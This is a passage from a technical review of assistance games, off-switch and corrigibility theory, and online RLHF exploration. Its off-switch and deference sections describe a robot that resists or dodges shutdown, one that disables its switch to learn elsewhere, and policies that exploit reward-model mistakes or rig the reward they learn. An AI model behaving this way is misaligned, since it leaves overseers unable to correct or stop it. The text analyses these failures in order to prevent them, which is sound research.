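| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model of the learning | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
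| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it is likely to be the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that look good or are still uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the learning was worse than no robot. The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the right model, because the training method only approximates the best robot. Copying the suggestions would have avoided this loss.

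In a variant where the robot chooses each round whether to act or let the person act, the trained robot first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally used what it had learned. A robot trained with a fully informed person skipped the first step.

These "people" were all short programs. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan regards the danger of ignoring human learning as the paper's main result. But he suspects the setting is too simple to be interesting, and says the paper would be stronger if it applied the idea to real human data.

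### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the plan for the house. Each action that brings the structure closer to the plan earns a point for both the person and the assistant, and each one that takes it further away loses a point. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, although most of them are invalid at any moment.

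They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The resulting assistant did nothing useful. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned to stop building. This resembles the turn-off phenomenon, but the cause is noisy training rather than a calculation about uncertainty. After several adjustments, including no longer rewarding the assistant for the person's progress, the PPO assistant still built only 7% of the house.

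AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can simulate moves because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. The person's plan and next action are unknown to an assistant, so AssistanceZero's network also predicts both, giving the plan as a probability for every type of block at each location. The search tries an assistant action, samples the person's response from the predicted actions, scores the result by averaging over the possible plans, and then predicts the plan again from the history with both actions added.

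Because the search updates its predictions along each branch, it can account for what the person's next moves will reveal. This makes AssistanceZero an implicit dual controller, much like Hu and Fisac's scenario tree. Probing also carries little penalty in this game, because a wrong block loses a point and removing it earns the point back. A guess that the person corrects therefore loses little besides time. The reward doesn't count the person's effort in correcting it.

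With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, the assistant built 27% of the house. The person's placing and breaking actions fell from 200 to 158, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. Switching off the search after training did not change the results, so the network had already learned what the search contributed.

The method depends heavily on how realistic the simulated person is. Programs trained only to build well were too fast and predicted real people's actions poorly. Programs trained only to imitate people, using 18 recorded sessions with five players, predicted actions well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a program that combines the two by searching for good moves while staying close to what an imitation program would do. After ten minutes, it had completed 75% of a house on its own, compared with 80% for real people.

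They then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next. Another started from that predictor and then learned to imitate a human expert assistant. This corresponds to supervised fine-tuning, the stage before training on human preferences. The last column shows ratings from 16 people, who each built the same house alone and with three different assistants, in varying order.

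| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Helpfulness to real people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none | not applicable |
| Predictor | 240 | 2.3% | not tested |
| Predictor with fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | not tested | not tested | 4.0 |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

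The study is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about the goal can produce a useful assistant in a fairly complex task. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than the usual way of training chatbots, because the comparison left out reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues say this method does not fit Minecraft easily because it is hard to rate a single action, such as a step to the left. Minecraft also provides an exact score for every block during training. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a second language model to judge whether a task is complete, which would bring back the problem of estimating the reward.

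### How fast a pair can learn to cooperate

AssistanceZero has no performance guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides guarantees for a simpler game that repeats for $T$ rounds. In each round the person has a preference $\theta_t$, which may differ from the last one. The person sees it and acts, the assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robots in the earlier games, this assistant sees the reward.

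A good pair of policies is a shared code in which the assistant has a set response to each of the person's actions. In the long run, the algorithms are guaranteed only a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed code chosen in hindsight. If that code would earn 90 points per 100 rounds, the algorithms are guaranteed about 57.

The fraction comes from a known limit on computation. Suppose the person has $k$ signals that serve no other purpose, and each response by the assistant suits some preferences but not others. Finding the best code then means choosing $k$ responses that together suit as many preferences as possible. A simple method is to keep adding the response that suits the most preferences not yet covered. Each addition closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best possible choice, so after $k$ additions the method has achieved at least

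$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

of the best possible coverage. This is 75% for two signals and 67% for five, and it approaches $1 - 1/e$ as the number grows. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for every problem of this kind unless P = NP. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the barrier to learning, under the similar assumption that RP and NP differ (RP is the class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve with errors on one side only). The barrier concerns the hardest large games, and a pair with few signals and few responses can simply check every code.

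Regret against this benchmark grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The person plans a code for both players, follows their own half of it and changes the code only about $\sqrt{T}$ times. The assistant doesn't need to know the plan, because it learns by trial and error which response to each of the person's actions brings the highest reward. A learner tracking $p$ changes over $T$ rounds has regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$.

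The rate improves to about $\sqrt{T}$ if the person and the assistant agree in advance on how to communicate a new code. The person then announces each change through a short string of actions, and the assistant adopts the new responses without having to discover them. With this agreement, cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with about 10,000 times as many without it. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors, and whether a pair can achieve this rate without the agreement is an open question.

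All this assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has played, regret can grow in proportion to $T$. With three preferences and two signals, the adversary can always pick a preference that the pair will communicate correctly at most half the time. The best code in hindsight handles the two most common preferences, which make up at least two thirds of the rounds, so the pair scores at least one sixth of a point per round less than that code. Real preferences may respond to an assistant without being chosen to defeat it, and the theorem does not establish how much a pair would lose in that case.

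A more practical limitation is that the person also has to follow the algorithm, which means solving an optimisation problem in every round. The theorem therefore describes two cooperating programs better than it describes a person with a household robot.

### An assistant that can be switched off

A shared objective also gives a robot a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the person. Only the person knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person lets it go ahead when $U$ is positive and switches it off otherwise.

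Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and deferring to the person is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$. Deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot's belief gives some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$. In dual control terms, deferring is a perfectly informative probe that carries no penalty.

The value of waiting depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose its belief about $U$ is Gaussian with a mean of 1, so acting at once has an expected value of 1.

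| Standard deviation of the belief | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 0.00000001 |

The gain is always positive, but even a tiny cost of waiting outweighs the last figure.

People also make mistakes with switches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red button. For a Gaussian belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that the gain from deferring is

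$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on $U$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

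In a made-up example, an action is worth 2 if it does no harm and −8 if it does, and the person makes the wrong decision 10% of the time in either case. If the robot gives harm a probability of 10%, acting at once is worth 1.00 and deferring to the person is worth 1.54, so the robot defers. If it gives harm a probability of 1%, acting is worth 1.90 and deferring 1.77, so the robot acts. Acting and deferring are worth the same when the probability of harm is about 2.7%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what they want.

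The original game gives all the private information to the person. In practice, the machine often knows things the person does not, such as how well software it has written will work. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies the case where the person knows the reward and the machine knows the quality of the action it proposes.

### When the assistant is confident and wrong

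A robot defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. As it learns more from other sources, it has less to learn from that decision, and eventually it has no reason to wait. This does little harm if its beliefs are accurate, since it will do what the person would have allowed anyway. But a robot with a wrong model can become just as confident and stop deferring when the person most needs to switch it off. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

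Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ starts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The robot takes 99 readings of $U$ from the person's everyday behaviour, each with a standard error of 2, and they average 1. The standard deviation of its belief falls to 0.2, and the gain from deferring falls from 0.40 to almost nothing. Now suppose the readings overstate $U$ by 3 because the model counts habit as enjoyment, so the true value is −2. The robot becomes confident just as quickly, because the variance of its Gaussian belief does not depend on the readings' values.

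The person may then press the switch. If the robot allows for even one accidental press in a thousand, it will dismiss this one as an accident, because it gives a negative $U$ a probability of only about 3 in 10 million. After the press, it still gives the action a 99.97% probability of being good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the switch is the only source of information about the objective. If other sources exist, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

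Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of the harm a programming error can do. A robot has a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot believes the risky option is worth $2 + 52\theta$, so it takes that option whatever the person recommends and whatever it believes about $\theta$. In 5% of cases the error occurs and $\theta$ is 1, and the person loses 50. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and since the most anyone can earn is 2, the person would be better off without the robot. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

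The theorem about deferring is still true, but it assumes that the robot's belief about the person is correct. Carey argues that relying on this assumption defeats the purpose of an off switch, which is meant for when everything else has gone wrong.

One reply is that designers should give the robot an accurate measure of its own uncertainty, including the chance that its model is wrong. The robot could, for instance, assume that what the person wants drifts over time. If the robot in the example assumes that $U$ shifts by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 between readings, its uncertainty never falls much below 1. When its estimate is 1, deferring is then still worth about 0.10 however long it has been learning, although this assumption does not correct the bias in the readings.

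Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a robot more cautious, by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence warrants, makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Carey adds that no designer can list every way in which a model might be wrong, and that reasoning about all possible worlds and values is intractable. The same objection applies to a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts the person's instructions. The check can catch some errors, but the robot will still resist correction when it has a kind of error the check misses.

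*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The second is hard to meet, since people often want to stop a machine because they have noticed something it has missed.

Another reply is to program the robot to obey the shutdown command unconditionally, rather than rely on its judgement. This works in Carey's game. The person recommends the safe option and then orders a shutdown. A sound robot takes the safe option and receives a reward of 1, while a faulty one ignores the advice but shuts down before it does any harm, so the average reward is 0.9. But if the robot can take a route on which it never receives the command, the faulty version will take it. A large reward for shutting down makes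 even a sound robot shut down instead of doing anything useful. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct route, but fails if the detour yields even slightly more.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can secure every standard requirement for accepting correction across a broad class of problems. That class includes an action that lets the agent replace its own reward with a permanently higher one. The paper therefore gives the agent several rewards in strict order of priority. Those that protect the off switch and rule out tampering come first, and the reward for the ordinary task only guides the choice among the actions they allow. The result still depends on getting the safety rewards right, which is probably easier than getting the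 whole model of the person right, and engineers can test whether a machine obeys a shutdown command without first working out what its owner wants.

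## Language models trained on rounds of human comparisons

Most chatbots learn what people want in a simpler way than an assistance game. Their developers repeat a loop of four steps:

1. The current model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. People, or another model standing in for them, pick the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers fit a reward function $r$ to the choices collected so far, usually with the Bradley-Terry model.
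4. They adjust the chatbot's policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the chatbot as it was before any training on comparisons. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. For each prompt, the best policy is

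$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

Raising an answer's estimated reward by 1 therefore multiplies its odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, were about 0.01 to 0.02. Only the size of $\beta$ relative to the spread of rewards matters, so values from different systems are hard to compare. Many developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which merges steps 3 and 4 by solving the formula above for the reward and fitting the policy to the choices directly.

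Offline training goes through the loop once, with a single large set of comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and perform simulated robot tasks from comparisons of short video clips. When they trained the reward model offline, using only early comparisons, it did poorly. As an agent's behaviour changed, it reached situations that the early clips had not shown, and the reward model judged them wrongly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up endless identical rallies.

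### Certainty equivalence with built-in noise

A policy that maximises the latest estimated reward is certainty equivalent, or *greedy*, as it is usually called in this field. Sampling is *passive* when both answers in each pair come from the current policy. The seller and the self-tuning regulator got stuck under certainty equivalence because their actions stopped varying in a useful way. A greedy chatbot keeps varying its answers because the penalty makes its policy random. Developers use the penalty mainly to stop the model from drifting into text that the reward model scores too highly, but it also works like the test signal an engineer adds to a regulator's input.

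*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* shows how weak this signal can get. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every answer

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

This holds however wrong the estimated reward is, so the policy always gives some probability to any answer that the reference model gives. But the lower limit falls very fast as $\beta$ gets smaller.

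An example made for this text shows the effect. The reference model gives the best answer to some prompt with probability 0.001. That answer is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, but the learned reward wrongly scores it 0 and all the others 1. The policy then gives the best answer with probability

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

This is about once in 2,700 draws at $\beta = 1$ and once in 22 million at $\beta = 0.1$. The table also shows the loss, measured in true reward minus the penalty, until the best answer first appears in a comparison.

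| $\beta$ | Draws per appearance | Loss per round | Total loss if both answers come from the policy | Total loss if one comes from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 0.0016 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 148,000 | 0.028 | 2,100 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 22 million | 0.31 | 3.5 million | 310 |

At $\beta = 1$ the mistake hardly matters, since even a chatbot that knew the true rewards would give the best answer only 0.27% of the time, compared with 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. The algorithm in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* removes most of the delay by taking one answer in each pair from the reference model. The best answer must still appear more than once to correct the reward, because raters prefer the better answer only 73% of the time. A learner that starts with even odds between the right and wrong rewards needs six or seven such comparisons on average to reach odds of 20 to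 1 in favor of the right ones.

The opposite mistake is easier to discover. Suppose the learned reward assigns 1 to a bad answer that the reference model produces with probability 0.001, and 0 to everything else. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy produces this answer 96% of the time, so raters see it immediately. In general, a greedy learner tests the answers it overrates and avoids the ones it underrates.

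Even an overrated answer can go uncorrected if the policy gives no other answer, because comparing an answer with itself reveals nothing. When both answers are drawn from the policy, about one pair in 12 contains a different answer at $\beta = 0.1$, but only one in 240,000 does at $\beta = 0.05$. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) warn in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that drawing both answers from the current policy can cause this kind of failure even when the reference model gives good answers often enough. Real chatbots seldom repeat a long answer word for word, so the practical danger is probably a policy whose answers all share the same flaw.

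### Exponential data or logarithmic regret

Two theorems about greedy learning seem to disagree. Xie and colleagues prove that passive sampling can need an amount of data exponential in $1/\beta$. Their example has two answers, worth 1 and 1/2, and the reference model gives the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. As long as the policy draws only the worse answer, nothing in the data moves online DPO away from the reference model. With a probability of about 37%, this lasts for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is 260 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$, 134,000 at 0.01 and 36 billion at 0.005. In each of these rounds, the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8.

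*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, on the other hand, proves that greedy regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

$$\frac{4}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ measures how many different comparisons can still surprise the learner. The factor in front of $d$ is 80 at $\beta = 1$, about $5 \times 10^{10}$ at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $10^{46}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. Since no policy in this setting can lose more than 2 per round, the bound at $\beta = 0.1$ is no use for the first tens of billions of rounds.

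The results are consistent because they apply in different settings. The logarithmic bound holds as $T$ grows without limit while $\beta$ and the reference model stay fixed, so any exponential factor is a constant. In the lower bound's setting, the best answer becomes rarer as $\beta$ falls, and the bound covers the rounds before the learner has found that answer.

The greedy paper leaves open whether its exponential factor is necessary, but the example from Xie and colleagues suggests that some exponential factor is. The greedy algorithm always takes one answer from the reference model, which makes no difference in that example because the stuck policy is the reference model. If the algorithm breaks ties unfavourably, its regret reaches at least $e^{1/(8\beta)}/16$ with probability about 37%. The true factor may be far smaller than $e^{2/\beta}$, but it is still exponential.

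This is because $\beta$ determines how rare an answer can be and still be worth finding. An answer worth 1 more than any other makes up at least half of the optimal policy's output if the reference model gives it with a probability above roughly $e^{-1/\beta}$. This includes answers that the reference model gives once in 22,000 draws at $\beta = 0.1$, and once in 485 million at $\beta = 0.05$. A method that relies on drawing such answers by chance therefore cannot be fast.

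The simulations in the greedy paper do not test this. They used six possible actions and values of $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1. In the main comparison, at $\beta = 1$, greedy sampling did almost as well as more sophisticated methods, as one would expect with such a strong penalty.

### How optimism can fail

The usual alternative is *optimism*, which means acting as if uncertain rewards were as high as the data allow. This is the idea behind Campi's "bet on the best". With language models, it is usually an explicit bonus for probing.

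Xie and colleagues add such a bonus to online DPO by changing one line of code. Their algorithm, XPO, compares an answer from the current policy with one from the reference model. The bonus lowers the probability of the reference answers seen so far, which leaves more probability for other answers. The amount of data XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover the candidate policies, rather than on the reference model's coverage. In the two-answer example, this removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. The amount of data still grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because comparisons provide little information when one answer almost always wins.

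In a small test, a language model trained with XPO averaged 59.6 on academic benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for a model that had used four times as much data. However, both answers in the test came from the current policy, not from the sampling rule in the main theorem.

Li and Yan show that optimism can itself prevent learning. They analyse VPO, an optimistic method that draws both answers from its current policy and measures uncertainty relative to a fixed baseline. Suppose there are three answers, worth 1, 0 and 0, the reference model gives each equally often, and the baseline is the best answer. Until VPO compares the other two with the baseline, their rewards relative to it are uncertain, so optimism favours them. VPO therefore draws those two and compares them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, it loses at least 1/2 per round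 for up to $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds. The reference model covers the best answer well, so the failure comes from the optimism bonus, which leads the policy to make the wrong comparisons.

Comparing every new answer with one from the reference model avoids that problem but can make good answers hard to tell apart. Suppose two good answers are worth 10 and 8, and the reference model nearly always gives one worth 0. The answer worth 10 loses to the reference model's answer about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the one worth 8 loses about once in 3,000, so telling them apart takes thousands of comparisons. If raters compared the two good answers directly, they would prefer the better one 88% of the time.

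Li and Yan's method compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and updates the baseline every round. The baseline answers therefore improve along with the policy. Their bound on regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, with no exponential factors. This is much worse than $\log T$ in the limit but may be the better guarantee over any realistic number of rounds. The bound applies to a fixed list of possible answers and grows at least with the square of their number, so it cannot be used directly for free text.

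### Coverage that improves during training

Coverage plays much the same role here as excitation does in control. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, represent each answer by a vector of features and write $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ for the covariance of those features among the answers that $\pi$ gives. They measure how well $\pi$ covers the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by the smallest $C$ for which

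$$\mathbb{V}(\pi^*) \preceq C\,\mathbb{V}(\pi).$$

If $C$ is 50, the optimal policy's answers vary 50 times as much as the collected answers in some direction. Unlike persistent excitation, coverage requires the collected answers to vary only in directions where the optimal policy's answers vary.

Kim and colleagues study how coverage, which most earlier theory treated as fixed, changes during online DPO with passive sampling. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the optimal one and covers it better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for learning from the reference model's answers alone. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the data needed online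 and multiplies the data needed offline by 100.

With batches of a fixed size, this pace can't continue indefinitely. One comparison provides a Fisher information of at most 0.25 about a difference in reward, so measuring a difference with a standard error of 0.01 takes at least 40,000 comparisons, however well the learner chooses them. The fast rate presumably describes the stage when poor coverage is the main obstacle. The first batch also has to be large enough to make up for the reference model's own poor coverage, so the result doesn't solve the problem in the two-answer example. To address that problem, Kim and colleagues instead suggest using experimental design to choose a spread of answers before training starts. In their model, this needs only two rounds and does not depend on the reference model's coverage.

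Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that greedy methods look slower than they are because the usual measure of regret is too strict. That measure compares the learner's whole random policy with the optimal one, so small errors in the probabilities keep adding to the regret. If regret counts only whether the learned reward ranks the best answer first, the expected total stays bounded however long training lasts. For offline training, the expected error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

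The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that, under every candidate, the best answer beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The margin assumption is strong for open-ended prompts, which often have several answers of nearly equal quality. The bounded total can also be very large. In the example with the rare best answer, a learner that started from the wrong reward at $\beta = 0.1$ would need about 11 million comparisons to see that answer if it drew both answers from its policy, compared with about 500 if it drew both from the reference model.

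### Tests on language models

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base their bonus on past comparisons. They write $\psi$ for the difference between two answers' feature vectors and make the bonus proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all earlier comparisons. With $\lambda = 1$ and vectors of length 1, the square root is 1 for a direction that no earlier comparison has touched and 0.1 for one that 99 comparisons have tested. Their sharper guarantee on regret also assumes that the expected value of $\psi\psi^\top$ is at least $\gamma I$ in every round, which is a form of persistent excitation.

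The experiment trained a language model with eight billion parameters for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human raters. The table compares the proposed method, DEPO, with ordinary online DPO and two other optimistic methods. AlpacaEval 2 is a public benchmark that uses a different judge from the one in training. The last column measures how evenly the comparisons covered the feature space, with 1 meaning perfectly even.

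| Method | AlpacaEval 2 score | Win rate on general prompts, training judge | Evenness of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Online DPO | 36.1 | 91.2% | 0.73 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 91.6% | 0.75 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 92.4% | 0.77 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 92.8% | 0.81 |

On AlpacaEval 2, online DPO gained 26 points without the bonus and 31 with it. In a separate experiment, a program replaced the raters, running the model's code and choosing whichever answer passed more tests. The share of medium-difficulty problems solved rose from 3.8% to 14.5% with online DPO and to 18.8% with DEPO.

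Zhang and colleagues also found that drawing both answers from the current policy worked better than pairing one from the previous policy with one from the reference model. The win rates were 92.5% and 91.7%, and the gap in average reward was larger. They suggest that comparisons with the reference model become too easy, as in the example with rewards of 10, 8 and 0. On these prompts, at least, the reference model's variety seems to have mattered less than closely matched answers. Changing $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1 moved DEPO's final win rate by less than one point, but this is little evidence about passive sampling because all of these runs used the bonus.

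In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind obtained much larger savings in data. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model and simulated the raters with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. For each prompt, the Gemma model wrote 16 answers. A hundred small networks attached to Gemma's own reward model then predicted how a rater would judge each pair of answers, and the algorithm sent the simulated raters the pair on which these predictions varied most.

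This targets pairs on which the networks disagree, which aren't necessarily pairs whose answers are closely matched. If half the networks give an answer a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16. If they all give it 50%, the variance is zero, even though nobody can predict the rater's choice. In one example, the task was to say whether a comment was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

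With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that with a million choices it would match offline training on a billion. The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold one depends on two fitted curves keeping their shape far beyond the data. The same simulator provided the training choices and judged the final answers, so the experiment shows how efficiently the method learns the simulator's preferences, not how well those preferences match what people want.

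The method also selects only among answers the policy has already written. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 1.6% chance of being among the 16. Choosing informative pairs makes better use of a policy's variety, but it does not directly make rare answers more likely.

### Overoptimisation across rounds

A policy can score well by exploiting mistakes in the reward model. The estimated reward then keeps rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. New comparisons should help, because a greedy policy soon produces the answers that the reward model overrates, and raters can rank them lower.

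Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using simulated preferences so they could check the learned rewards against the true ones. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models became more accurate, but the gains also got smaller. Restarting each round from the original model was robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started from a later model often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round. New data can correct the reward model without undoing what the policy learned from the old one.

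The limit on the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also depends on the reference model staying the same. If developers instead penalise each round's departure from the previous round's policy, the changes multiply. Five rounds at $\beta = 1$ with the same estimated reward produce the same policy as one round at $\beta = 0.2$. Asghari and colleagues penalise departures from a moving average of recent policies, so their policy can also end up far from where it started.

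The researchers report that earlier online algorithms "tank": their performance collapses after some number of batches. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoids the collapse but gives worse results than the researchers' method, which adds a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to each training signal. Without the nudge, the signal for an answer is its predicted chance of winning minus one half, so the algorithm lowers the probability of likely losers as strongly as it raises that of likely winners. Lowering an answer's probability moves probability to other text, some of which no rater has seen, and this may be why a slight bias towards raising probabilities helps. The researchers show that the nudge works but don't isolate the cause.

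### What more comparisons cannot correct

More sampling cannot find an answer to which the reference model gives zero probability. As Kang notes, the penalised update only reweights answers that the reference model can already produce, and choices between those answers determine rewards only for them. Language models seldom give any text a probability of exactly zero, but an answer with a probability of $10^{-20}$ also won't turn up in practice. Developers can add such answers from other sources, such as human experts or a stronger model.

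More comparisons also cannot correct a mistake that raters keep making. Suppose a careful answer is worth 1 more than a careless one, but the careless one sounds more confident and raters treat that confidence as worth 2. They will choose the careless answer 73% of the time. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million reduces the standard error of that share from 1.4 percentage points to 0.04, but the learned reward still favours the careless answer by 1. Developers cannot detect the mistake from the choices alone, because the choices would look the same if confidence really were worth that much. They need other evidence, such as the results of checking answers against facts or running code. The executable tests that Zhang and colleagues used are useful here, although a program can pass an incomplete set of tests for the wrong reasons.

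A single reward function may also misdescribe what raters want. If 60% of them prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a reward function fitted to their pooled choices will favour short answers for everyone. More choices from the same pool only give a better estimate of the average, and serving both groups requires knowing who is asking. Pooled choices can also be circular, with most raters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single reward function can represent. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* covers circular preferences by looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average, after allowing for the penalty. The method's regret is again logarithmic, but the constant now contains $e^{9/\beta}$, and the policy still serves the pool as a whole rather than each group separately.

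## When a learner can steer the reward it will learn

If a system is scored by whichever reward function it ends up learning, it can do well by learning one that is easy to satisfy. A seller learning about demand has no such incentive, because it earns less when it misjudges demand. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a learner that acts while it learns can steer its reward in this way, and how it may do so.

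The running example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts a reward function that will yield 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts one that will yield 1, because in this example it is easier to do well in banking. Suppose the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then asks the mother to get the higher reward. The child learns nothing from her answer and is in effect choosing the career when deciding which parent to ask.

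### Rigging and influence

A *history*, $h$, is the full record of a learner's actions and observations. A reward function $R$ gives each history a number. Armstrong and colleagues define a *reward-learning process* $\rho$ as any rule that gives each candidate reward function a probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ once the history is complete. This definition is so loose that, as Armstrong points out in *Learning and manipulating learning*, it even covers a machine that writes its own goal on the ground and then obeys the writing.

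The learner chooses its policy $\pi$ to maximise

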